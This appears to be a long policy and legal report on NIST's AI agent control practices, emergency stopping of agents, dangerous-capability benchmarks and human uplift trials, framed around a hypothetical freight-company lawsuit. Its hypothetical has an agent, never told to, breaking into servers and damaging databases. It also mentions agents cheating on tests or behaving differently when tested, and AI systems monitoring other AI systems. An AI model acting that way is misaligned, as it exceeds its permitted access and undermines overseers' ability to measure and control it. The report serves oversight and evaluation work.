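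The agencies give most of these headings more detailed recommendations. An organisation should give an agent access only to what its task requires and tell it plainly what lies outside the task. Where possible, it should let the agent reach only approved network addresses, and should route that traffic through a monitored gateway. It should write a control policy that sets out its response to defined situations, with infrastructure to enforce the policy automatically, and should run drills. People as well as AI systems should test the controls before anyone relies on them. The agencies would allow AI systems to do this testing only where a mistake could not harm critical systems.

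Some of the advice is stricter than industry practice. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, had told Congress earlier that month that leading companies do almost exactly this because people cannot read so much data. The agencies also want companies to work with independent auditors, and want executives to hear about a project's risks and then help decide whether to pause or restart it.

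The practices on evidence may be the most valuable to a plaintiff. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, they involve tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agent did, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. The freight company would want all of these from the developer. Records of near-misses could matter even more, because courts also use the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty of care. A developer that has recorded three near-misses involving servers would struggle to argue that a fourth event was unforeseeable. Hoefer notes that a candid report is as useful to a plaintiff as to an engineer, which gives companies a reason to write less candid ones.

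The agencies leave some difficult technical work for later, including incident severity scores and how to test controls with AI systems where a mistake could damage critical systems. They tell each organisation to establish its own severity scoring for control incidents, so until a common scale exists, one company may call an event "minor" that another would call "serious".

A workshop in May 2026 had already produced a longer list. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended, and NIST published their views in November as Internal Report 8621. NIST's bulletin about the report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists several areas for future work. The agency wants to update its general guide to incident response, explore new resources to help model developers prepare, and work on monitoring, evidence collection and the sharing of information about incidents.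 It also needs to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

That last gap matters in court because, if the freight company sues both the developer and the consultants, each may say that the other should have been watching the agent. A published division of duties would make it harder for both to escape blame. The existing guide is of limited use here because NIST wrote it for cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is normally the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, showed participants that an AI system can play several roles in an incident, including victim and tool for deceiving people.

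### A specification for stopping an agent

Under Practice 1.7, organisations should build mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity" after detecting an incident or near-miss. The developer's expert could testify that ten minutes is rapid for a large computer system, and the freight company's expert could testify that rapid means ten seconds, without either contradicting the practice. Turning the practice into a specification would take four additions.

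The practice implies timing the mechanism from detection, but someone has to decide when the timing ends. An agent may have started other programs, handed work to other agents or scheduled jobs for later. A sensible measure would run from detection to the last effect that any of these has on a system outside the agent's workspace. Detection time needs a separate measure, since a mechanism that works in two seconds is of little use if detection comes a day late.

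The specification also has to define the condition in which the agent should leave its work when it is stopped. An agent that stops halfway through updating the freight company's truck schedule could cause the damage the stop was meant to prevent. The laboratory should therefore record both how long the stop took and whether it left any changes unfinished.

To test the mechanism, a laboratory could run the agent on a published set of long tasks in a closed copy of a business network, give the stop order at random moments, and time each stop using records that the agent cannot alter. If the mechanism misses the time limit in 1% of cases, the chance that it would succeed 299 times in a row is 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5%. A laboratory that sees 299 successes and no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the mechanism succeeds at least 99% of the time. To make the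 same claim while allowing one failure, it needs 473 trials. Both figures assume that the test tasks resemble the agent's real work, and the developer and plaintiff would probably argue about that.

The developer has to pay for the mechanism and for false alarms, which interrupt useful work. At the May workshop, Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advised organisations to work out beforehand what they can isolate "without breaking production" and what doing nothing would cost.

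**A pass level.** The right time limit depends on the cost and how quickly an agent does harm. Suppose a developer has ten genuine alarms a year and each agent causes $2,000 of harm per second until it stops. The yearly cost in the table includes false alarms.

| Design | Time to stop | Yearly cost | Yearly harm after the alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on call | 10 minutes | $0.3 million | $12 million | $12.3 million |
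| Automatic stop | 30 seconds | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |
| Automatic stop with a separate network cut-off | 2 seconds | $1.5 million | $0.04 million | $1.54 million |

The automatic stop is the best choice here. Relying on the engineer would be negligent under Hand's formula, because spending another $0.3 million a year would avert $11.4 million of harm. The network cut-off would cost $0.9 million more than the automatic stop and avert only another $0.56 million of harm. The cut-off becomes worth buying if agents do more than about $3,200 of harm per second, which they might in a bank or a power company. A single limit of 30 seconds would therefore suit some developers badly, as would a single required score for monitors.

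American workplace rules for power presses deal with a similar problem. If a press uses a light beam to detect a worker's hand, the beam must be far enough away for the press to stop before the hand reaches it. The minimum distance is the press's measured stopping time multiplied by an assumed hand speed of 63 inches per second. A press that takes 0.2 seconds to stop needs its beam at least 12.6 inches away, and a slower press needs its beam further away. NIST could write a similar formula for agents. An agent whose changes take effect only after an hour's delay could safely take a minute to stop, but an agent with direct control of a live database would have to stop faster.

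NIST has described the practice, defined the events that should trigger it, and advised testing the controls and holding drills. It has not specified when timing should stop, a shared set of tasks, a number of trials or a time limit, and it has not published measured costs for competing designs. Those costs would also matter to a plaintiff who has to show a reasonable alternative design. NIST could produce most of this information in a laboratory, but the figure for harm per second has to come from real incidents, which is a good reason for developers to follow the reporting practices.

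### Is NIST's guidance too open-ended?

In *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (2024), Choi argues that NIST's software guidance is too open-ended to serve as a standard. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy had proposed protecting software makers from some liability if they developed their products securely, and had named NIST's guidance on secure development as a source for the rules. If a careless company can truthfully say it follows the guidance, a court cannot use the guidance to distinguish it from a careful one, and a law that protects everyone who follows the guidance will protect the careless company too.

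The criticism is hard to answer for the AI Risk Management Framework, because each developer sets its own measures and limits. A court could check whether a developer had gone through the process, which may expose a company that did nothing, but it could not use the framework to determine whether an agent should stop within ten seconds or ten minutes.

Choi's argument applies less well to the October practices. A jury can establish whether a developer restricted an agent to approved network addresses, whether it ran drills, and whether only AI systems tested its controls. The agencies often add "where possible", which lets a developer skip a precaution, but it would then have to explain why the precaution was impossible. Choi is right about the practice on stopping an agent, though, because "rapidly" is no more definite than anything in the framework.

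NIST's defenders can reply that fixed designs quickly become outdated, and the agency's experience with passwords supports them. Its 2003 guidance encouraged organisations to require special characters and regular password changes. Many still did so long after researchers found that people responded by choosing weak, predictable passwords. In 2017 NIST advised against requiring regular changes unless there was evidence of a breach. A court that had treated the old advice as the definition of reasonable care would have penalised companies for adopting better practices.

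AI changes faster than passwords. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models with NIST's centre, finds in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk. AISI plans to develop new practices with companies and expects that these could later inform formal standards. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise expect new technical solutions to keep changing how organisations carry out the agencies' ten practices.

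NIST does not always revise its documents quickly. According to Nelson's history of the agency's incident response guide, NIST revised the guide in 2012 and not again until 2025. NIST (2025) described the later revision as a way to build incident response into all of an organisation's risk management. General advice of that kind can remain useful for 13 years, but a required design for an AI agent would probably be outdated within two.

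But this objection is much weaker against publishing a test method than against freezing a design. The procedure for timing a stop would work even on an agent built in an entirely different way, though the time limit would go out of date sooner. The hand speed in the government's 1970s press rule, 63 inches per second, is still usable because human hands have not become faster. Agents do become faster, and one that works ten times as quickly may do ten times as much harm before it stops, so NIST would have to measure their speed again for each generation of models.

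A workable compromise is to keep the test method stable and put the limits and example designs in dated annexes that expire. Developers would then have a definite target, and the expiry date would show when a design was no longer current advice. NIST, a small agency, would have to update the annexes regularly. If one expired without a replacement, a court would have only the test results, though these would still be more useful than a vague term such as "rapidly".

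### How would NIST know whether a standard works?

A developer can pass every test in a standard without making anyone safer if the tests measure the wrong thing. NIST published *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report on this problem by an economist at New York University. Lane finds that no formal or shared method exists for measuring whether AI standards achieve their goals. Few of the main international AI standards committee's projects have focused on measurement, and none has dealt with measuring how AI systems in use affect society. The report represents Lane's views and not necessarily NIST's.

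Lane proposes tracing a standard from the resources that go into it, through the work and the published text, to changes in what companies do and then to the goals. For the stopping standard, the resources would be staff time and laboratory computers, and the text would be the test method. Companies would then make agents that stop sooner, with the goal of reducing harm. An evaluator who found no reduction in harm could look for the step that failed. Developers may never have heard of the standard, which better publicity could fix, or they may have adopted it but it didn't suit their products.

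Showing that the standard caused an improvement is harder. An earlier version, *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane 2024), warns that companies that volunteer to use a standard differ from those that don't. Firms that helped develop LEED, a standard for environmentally friendly buildings, and adopted it early were probably unusual already, so a simple comparison with other firms would overstate its effect. The same would be true if the most cautious AI developers adopted the stopping standard first, because they might have fewer serious incidents even without it.

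The number of reported incidents could also make a developer look less safe than it is. A developer that adopts the October practices will monitor its agents more closely and record its near-misses, so its reported incidents may rise even if its agents have become safer. A plaintiff's lawyer could present the increase as proof of carelessness. The average loss per incident, or the stopping time on a common test, would be a fairer measure.

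Lane points out that AI standards usually arrive after companies have put the technology on the market, so an evaluator can collect data on the same firms before and after a standard appears. Someone would have to start collecting before NIST publishes, and the evaluator would still have to separate the effect of the standard from that of newer models. Randomised trials would give clearer answers but can be extremely expensive. To compare ways of stopping an agent, however, a developer could run a fairly cheap trial by randomly assigning its own customers to two acceptable designs and comparing the losses.

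As an example of evaluation costs, Lane cites a federal task force's recommendation to spend $5 million a year on outside evaluation of a proposed national AI research service, which was to have a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. The same share of the $11.0 million that NIST counted for its AI centre in 2026 would be about $127,000 a year, perhaps enough to employ one researcher.

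## How can automated tests measure a dangerous capability?

To find out whether a model needs a particular safeguard, a laboratory has to measure what the model can do. The cheapest way is an automated benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a computer gives to the model and then grades. On 30 January 2026, NIST's AI centre released a draft guide to these benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, which covers both language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by 31 March, and the agency does not appear to have published a final version of the guide.

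Other governments have built on NIST's draft. The international network that NIST's centre founded in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), finished a guide for independent testers in July 2026. The guide, *Best Practice* (2026), refers readers to the NIST draft for many details. It adds advice on getting the best performance out of a model but mostly leaves out tests of agents.

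Suppose that the developer in the freight company's case had wanted to know, before release, whether its agent could break into servers.

### Naming the harm and choosing tasks

NIST recommends that testers first write down which ability they want to measure and how they will use the result, according to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. "Hacking" is too vague, so a developer might define the ability as getting into a business's server without a password, using only the tools that customers' agents have.

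*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that testers also describe the route to harm, including who might cause it, what tools that person already has, and what obstacle the model removes. For a thief with no hacking skills, the obstacle may be finding a flaw in the server. In that case, a test of whether the model can write convincing emails would miss the danger, however well the model did.

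The tasks can measure an ability directly or by proxy, and NIST asks testers to document which. Breaking into practice servers is a fairly direct test of breaking into real ones. A multiple-choice exam on network security is a proxy, because a model could know the answers and still be unable to use them. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman for NIST's centre, gives a similar example of people claiming that a model can reason mathematically when the test measured only how often it answered maths problems correctly.

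Testers can't ask a model to help make a real weapon and wait for the result, so they often have to measure weapons-related abilities by proxy. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, worked with NIST's centre on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model about 67%. These scores measure chemical knowledge that might help someone make a weapon, but not how many people could make one.

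The tasks also have to be hard enough, because a benchmark on which every leading model gets almost everything right can't show which model is the most dangerous. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information about leading models, while recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks thought most relevant to real risks. An average over all the tasks could hide those gains.

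### Setting up the model and its tools

A model's score can change with its instructions, tools or time limits. NIST's draft has four principles for choosing these settings: the results should be comparable between models, the test should resemble real use, the cost should be manageable, and the set-up should bring out the model's abilities where the test's purpose requires it.

The first and last of these can conflict. Giving every model identical instructions looks fair, but those instructions may suit one model much better than another. NAAIMES recommends always grading answers in the same way, but letting the instructions vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do. That is normally the aim of a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a criminal will try other instructions if the first ones fail.

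Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for this search for a model's best performance. They risk adjusting the set-up until it happens to suit the particular tasks in the test. NAAIMES therefore suggests, as a starting point, using two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for adjusting the set-up and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 tasks, this might leave only 50 for the final score, and a score of 65% on 50 tasks has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. NAAIMES notes that the number of tasks in each part matters more than the percentage. The developer would do better to adjust its set-up on separate tasks and save all 200 for the final run.

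Testers should also record whether the model's safeguards were switched on. A test with safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer might get from the model, while a test with them off gives a better idea of what someone could do after stealing the model or defeating its protections. A low score with safeguards on may mean only that the model refused, and refusals are not always reliable. In the DualChem tests, models usually answered questions even after identifying a possible harmful use.

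### Running and grading the test

NAAIMES advises a small trial run before the full test, so that a faulty set-up does not waste a large computing budget. Testers should keep full records of the model's inputs, outputs, actions, exact version and settings. An expert witness would need these records to check the score later.

A computer can easily grade the server test if the developer hides a code on each server and counts a success whenever the agent returns it. But the agent might find the code in a file the testers left behind, or look up the solution online. For this reason, NIST's draft treats internet access as an especially consequential choice. NAAIMES recommends reading the records for signs of cheating, and using AI scanners to help when there are too many to read.

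Many other tasks have no single right answer, so testers use a second AI model as a judge. NAAIMES wants testers to compare a sample of the judge's grades with human grades. The judge's errors matter most when success is rare. If the judge wrongly accepts 10% of failed attempts, a model that can't do any of the tasks will appear to succeed at 10% of them.

Testers then choose how many times to run each task. NIST's draft presents this mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. They ran each task five times in a study of 14 leading models and found that agents often succeed on one run and fail on the next under identical conditions, or fail because someone rephrased the instructions.

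The Princeton researchers were mainly worried about agents that fail at useful work, but inconsistency can matter even more in a test of dangerous abilities. Suppose one agent always breaks into the same 130 of 200 servers and never into the other 70, while another has a 65% chance of breaking into any server on each attempt. Both have an average success rate of 65% per attempt. If an attacker can try each server five times, the first agent still gets into 65% of them, but the second gets into 1 − 0.35⁵, or about 99.5%, on average.

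### How certain is a score of 65%?

Suppose the developer's agent solves 130 of the 200 tasks (65%) in a single run. The developer wants to know how often the agent would succeed on servers of this kind. If the 200 tasks are an independent random sample of such servers, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 200), or 3.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 58% to 72%. If many laboratories repeated the procedure with new samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

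But tasks are seldom independent. The developer may have taken 20 server programs and written ten tasks for each. An agent that knows one program well will probably solve most of its ten tasks, so the tenth tells the developer less than the first did. Statisticians measure this similarity with a within-group correlation, which is 0 if tasks in a group are no more alike than any others and 1 if the agent always solves all of them or none. In groups of m tasks with correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

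1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten tasks in each group and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 2.8 raises it to 5.6 points and widens the interval to about 54% to 76%. The 200 tasks provide as much information as 71 independent ones.

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any agent that can solve at least 70% of such tasks. Both intervals contain 70%, so whether the law covers this agent depends on how it treats uncertainty. The agent is covered if the developer has to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 70%, but not if only the score counts or if a regulator has to show that the rate is above 70%.

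The table shows how the test's design affects a developer that must keep the whole interval below 70%. The correlation within groups is 0.2 throughout.

| Tasks in the test | Equivalent independent tasks | Interval for a score of 65% | Highest score that keeps the interval below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 independent tasks | 200 | 58% to 72% | 63% |
| 20 groups of 10 | 71 | 54% to 76% | 58.5% |
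| 20 groups of 100 | 96 | 55% to 75% | 60% |
| 40 groups of 10 | 143 | 57% to 73% | 62% |

Adding 20 new programs with ten tasks each helps more than writing ten times as many tasks for the same 20 programs. A standard that specified only the number of tasks would encourage developers to write quick variations on old tasks.

A rule based only on the score is also easy to abuse. An agent whose true rate is exactly 70% will score below 70% on nearly half of all tests with 200 independent tasks. If the developer runs three such tests and reports only the lowest score, there is about an 85% chance that the reported score will be below the 70% limit. Preregistration, which means settling the experiments before anyone begins testing the model, would make this selective reporting much harder. NAAIMES describes it as best practice.

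### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

The companion report NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse when they report intervals. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of tasks in the test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar tasks the testers could have used.

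If the agent solves the same 130 of the 200 tasks every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 65%. Its generalised accuracy is still uncertain, because a different 200 servers might have been harder or easier. A court would normally care about generalised accuracy, since the freight company's server was not in the test.

Repeated runs reduce the margin of error much more for benchmark accuracy than for generalised accuracy. Suppose the tasks are independent, and about a fifth of the variance comes from the agent's inconsistency on the same task and the rest from differences between tasks. With one run per task, the margin of error is about 3 points for benchmark accuracy and 6.6 for generalised accuracy. With five runs per task, the margins fall to 1.3 and 6 points. The developer would need more servers to reduce the margin for generalised accuracy much further.

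NIST's overview, *New Report*, says that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model did better than a rival's on a test, even if the evidence didn't show which would do better on new tasks.

### What a mixed model adds

NIST also recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields but that few AI evaluators use. It estimates the abilities of the AI models and the difficulty of the tasks together. A simple version for the server test would be

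log(pₘᵢ ÷ (1 − pₘᵢ)) = aₘ − gₖ − tᵢ

The terms have the following meanings:

- pₘᵢ is the probability that AI model m solves task i in one attempt. The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds of success.
- aₘ is the ability of AI model m. It is a "fixed effect", which the method estimates separately for each AI model.
- gₖ is the difficulty shared by all the tasks in group k, such as those for one server program. It is a "random effect": the method treats the groups as a sample from a larger population, in which difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²(g).
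- tᵢ is the additional difficulty of task i. It is another random effect, with mean 0 and variance σ²(t).

The method is "mixed" because it has both kinds of effect. It is "generalised" because the sum on the right predicts the odds rather than the probability itself, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1.

To get the generalised accuracy, the evaluator averages the probability of success over the whole distribution of difficulties. Suppose the agent's ability is 1 and the combined difficulties have a standard deviation of 2. The agent solves a task of average difficulty 73% of the time, but its average success rate over all tasks is about 65%. Two experts could quote different figures and disagree about whether the agent exceeds the 70% limit, so a rule has to specify which figure to use.

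NIST tried the approach on 22 leading language models and three public benchmarks. Its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The method also revealed problems that an average would hide. On a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with which questions were hard for the models. The models averaged roughly 83% on each of two other sets of tasks, but they were more consistent on individual questions in one set than in the other, as with the two agents that both break into 65% of servers.

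The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions that may not hold, including that difficulty follows a normal distribution and that the developer sorted the tasks into the right groups. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data. In a lawsuit, the opposing expert would want to check them too, which is another reason to keep the result of every attempt and not just the final score.

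### Reporting the result

NIST's draft recommends that testers report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) follows the first recommendation by showing 95% intervals. For the server test, testers might claim only that the agent, using these tools with safeguards off, solved 65% of 200 tasks on 20 server programs.

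The draft also encourages testers to consider publishing results for individual tasks, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers would make transcripts a prerequisite for judging safety. They also want reports to include the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, because an average counts a badly formatted answer the same as a deleted database. In the freight company's case, a transcript might show that the agent damaged databases while getting to the secret codes.

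Publishing the full details of a test could be dangerous. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a Canadian proposal under which testers explain their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous data and successful ways of defeating safeguards. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to consider readers without technical training, because insurers and certifiers increasingly use test results. Jurors also need test reports they can understand without technical training.

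### Contamination and NIST's sealed tests

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model may then repeat a memorized answer instead of working it out.

Suppose that 40 of the 200 server tasks had appeared online with their solutions, and the agent solved all 40. It solved 90 of the other 160, or 56%. The overall score of 65% would exaggerate how well it handles unfamiliar servers. The 40 successes still matter, because an agent that has memorised a break-in could repeat it on any real server with the same flaw. But the developer should report the two groups separately if it knows which tasks leaked. Often it won't know, and outsiders without access to the training data have even less chance of finding out.

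Keeping the questions secret reduces the problem, which is why Scale held back the DualChem questions. In July 2026 NIST launched a broader programme of sealed tests, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Researchers or companies submit unpublished data and a task, and developers volunteer models for testing. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment to keep the data from being used for training, and plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty (NIST, 2026).

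AITE does not yet measure dangerous capabilities. Its first three tests involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos, and it started with results from only one model. NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests and enough security for sensitive but unclassified government data, which might allow a sealed version of the server test. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting scores on AITE's few tasks to carry over to new ones.

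If nobody outside NIST can see the test tasks, then in a lawsuit the developer can't check whether they were fair, and the injured person can't check whether they were too easy. NIST could publish some example tasks, keep the rest sealed and let independent experts inspect the sealed ones under confidentiality rules. It would still have to replace the tasks regularly, since they become too easy even if they never leak.

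### What does a score show about real harm?

A high score shows that a model can do the tested tasks under the tested conditions, so it can help a plaintiff prove that the harm was foreseeable. But a model that scores 65% would not necessarily get into 65% of real companies' servers, which may be better protected and have staff who notice an intruder.

It also doesn't show how often the agent would break in without being told to. NAAIMES leaves that to a different kind of test, which measures a model's propensities. The freight company would want both results, because the consultants had asked only for prices. To measure uplift, or how much the model adds to what people can already do, evaluators need trials with human participants. NIST released a draft on such trials, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, in November 2026.

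A score is therefore not the probability of harm in Hand's formula, which also depends on how customers use the agent.

An agent with a dangerous capability can still score low if the set-up is poor, safeguards block the attempts, or the agent recognises the test and behaves differently. Corporate Compliance Insights, discussing another NIST draft on evaluation, warns that a passing score can create "the wrong kind of confidence". A court should give a low score more weight if the testers can show that they tried hard to get a high one.

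An agent that fails every task in a well-run test may still pose some risk. If it fails all 200 independent tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, agents that attacked 10,000 similar servers in a year could break into about 150 of them.

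## How do trials with people measure the danger AI adds?

Suppose the consultants in the freight company's case had carried out the break-in themselves, on purpose, using an AI assistant that gives advice but can't run programs. The freight company sues the assistant's developer, which replies that the consultants could have learned everything they needed from ordinary websites. An automated benchmark can't test that claim, because it measures what a model can do and not what people could have done without it.

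Researchers can study how much danger AI adds by setting similar people the same task and giving only some of them the AI. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had worked on such studies, most of which were randomised controlled trials (RCTs). They point out that "uplift" is a misnomer, because some studies find that AI does not improve people's performance.

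A court deciding factual causation asks much the same question, whether the harm would have happened anyway. Nobody can rerun the consultants' week without the assistant, but a trial's comparison group gives some idea of how it might have gone. The match is imperfect because a trial produces an average for a group, while the court has to decide about one firm. The court also asks what would have happened if the developer had taken reasonable care. A careful developer might still have released the assistant, but with a safeguard against hacking requests. In that case, it is best to compare people using the assistant with the safeguard to people using it without the safeguard. A trial that takes the assistant away could exaggerate the effect of the developer's carelessness.

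Uplift matters much less in the original version of the case, where nobody asked the agent to break in.

### From recruitment to analysis

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory. In it, 153 beginners attempted tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). "LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

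Researchers first choose participants who resemble the people they are worried about. Active Site wanted beginners, so it accepted only people with at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates. A random draw then decides who gets the AI, so that the groups differ only by chance. An independent statistician made Active Site's draw using NIST's Randomness Beacon, a public source of random numbers, so outsiders can check that nobody tampered with the draw. In a small trial, researchers may match people before the draw. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a study in which 40 people each spent eight hours trying to penetrate a test network. The researchers paired them by experience and randomly gave AI to one member of each pair.

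What a trial measures depends on which tools the comparison group can use. Active Site's comparison group had search engines, YouTube and read-only access to discussion forums, but filters blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had all of this plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured what models without those classifiers add to an internet without AI. A developer about to release a new model may care more about what it adds to an older model that everybody already has. If the older model would have helped participants just as much, the new one added no danger.

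The tasks are harmless proxies for the dangerous work. Active Site set five, from measuring small volumes of liquid accurately to producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Unlike a real offender, they didn't have to buy equipment, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project.

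Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI before the draw, and then up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. The time limit affects how many participants succeed, and if nearly all or nearly none did, the trial would reveal little about the AI. Participants were not allowed to study at home, though a real offender could.

The people who grade the work should not know which group it came from. At Active Site, two coordinators collected the samples and mixed the groups' work before grading. Participants, however, will know whether they have the AI, and those without it may try less hard as a result.

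Finally, researchers should preregister the main outcome and the analysis. Active Site registered its main outcome, completion of three core tasks, before the trial began. It registered the full statistical plan later, but before the analysts learned who had used AI. The main analysis included the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, because leaving them out might have inflated the results of whichever group lost more of its weaker members.

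### How many people does a trial need?

Suppose the developer recruits 100 people with skills like the consultants' and asks them to break into a practice server. Of the 50 with only the internet, 10 succeed (20%). Of the 50 who also have the assistant, 17 succeed (34%). The difference is 14 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 50 + 0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 50) = 0.088, or 8.8 points

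The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 31 points, so the result is consistent with both no effect and a large one. The developer's lawyer could truthfully tell a jury that the trial found no statistically significant uplift, and the freight company's lawyer could truthfully reply that the assistant may have more than doubled the success rate.

If p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with AI, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

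n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For rates of 20% and 34%, the developer needs about 154 people in each group. With only 50 people per group, the developer has about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. Many real trials are no larger. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants in total.

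Trials need far more people when success is rare, as the table shows for an AI that doubles the success rate.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 79 |
| 10% | 20% | 197 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,316 |

Catastrophic misuse is difficult to study with these trials because the success rate without AI is presumably very low. Researchers can choose easier tasks to get more successes, but the results are then weaker evidence about catastrophic harm.

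**From uplift to causation.** The freight company's lawyer wants to use the trial to estimate the probability that the assistant caused this particular break-in. If 34 people in 100 succeed with the assistant and 20 of them would have succeeded without it, the other 14, or 41% of the successes, needed it. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so 41% is not enough. The share passes 50% only if the assistant more than doubles the success rate. Some American courts have looked for a similar doubling of risk in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals.

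But the 41% is uncertain. The success rate with the assistant was 1.7 times the rate without it, and the 95% interval for this ratio runs from about 0.9 to 3.3, so the share of successes that depended on the assistant could be anything from none to about 70%. The share could also be higher than the ratio implies if the assistant misled some people who would otherwise have succeeded. Evidence about the consultants themselves may be more persuasive than any average. If their records show that they tried to get in for a week and failed, then succeeded an hour after asking the assistant, the jury has good reason to think they needed it.

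### What have the trials found?

In Active Site's trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). This result is weak evidence that AI was useless, because so few people succeeded in either group. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. By the formula above, they would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

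The AI group did, however, have a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks and a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis of all five tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42. Their statistical model gives a 95% probability that the true factor is between 0.74 and 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than the planned result, because researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data have more freedom to find an effect. Still, the evidence fits a modest benefit better than none. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

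Beginners gained much more from AI in a trial run entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that 57 people were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Active Site's participants could use all three too, so the tasks probably explain more of the gap between the two trials than the models do. Someone who can answer questions about a laboratory procedure may not be able to carry it out, so a court should give more weight to the trial whose tasks are closer to what the offender had to do.

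Developers also run their own trials, and may report them in less detail. Anthropic reported ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 in biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists these figures as purely descriptive. A ratio of 1.70 is hard to interpret without an interval, because the practice-server trial produced the same ratio and its result was compatible with no uplift.

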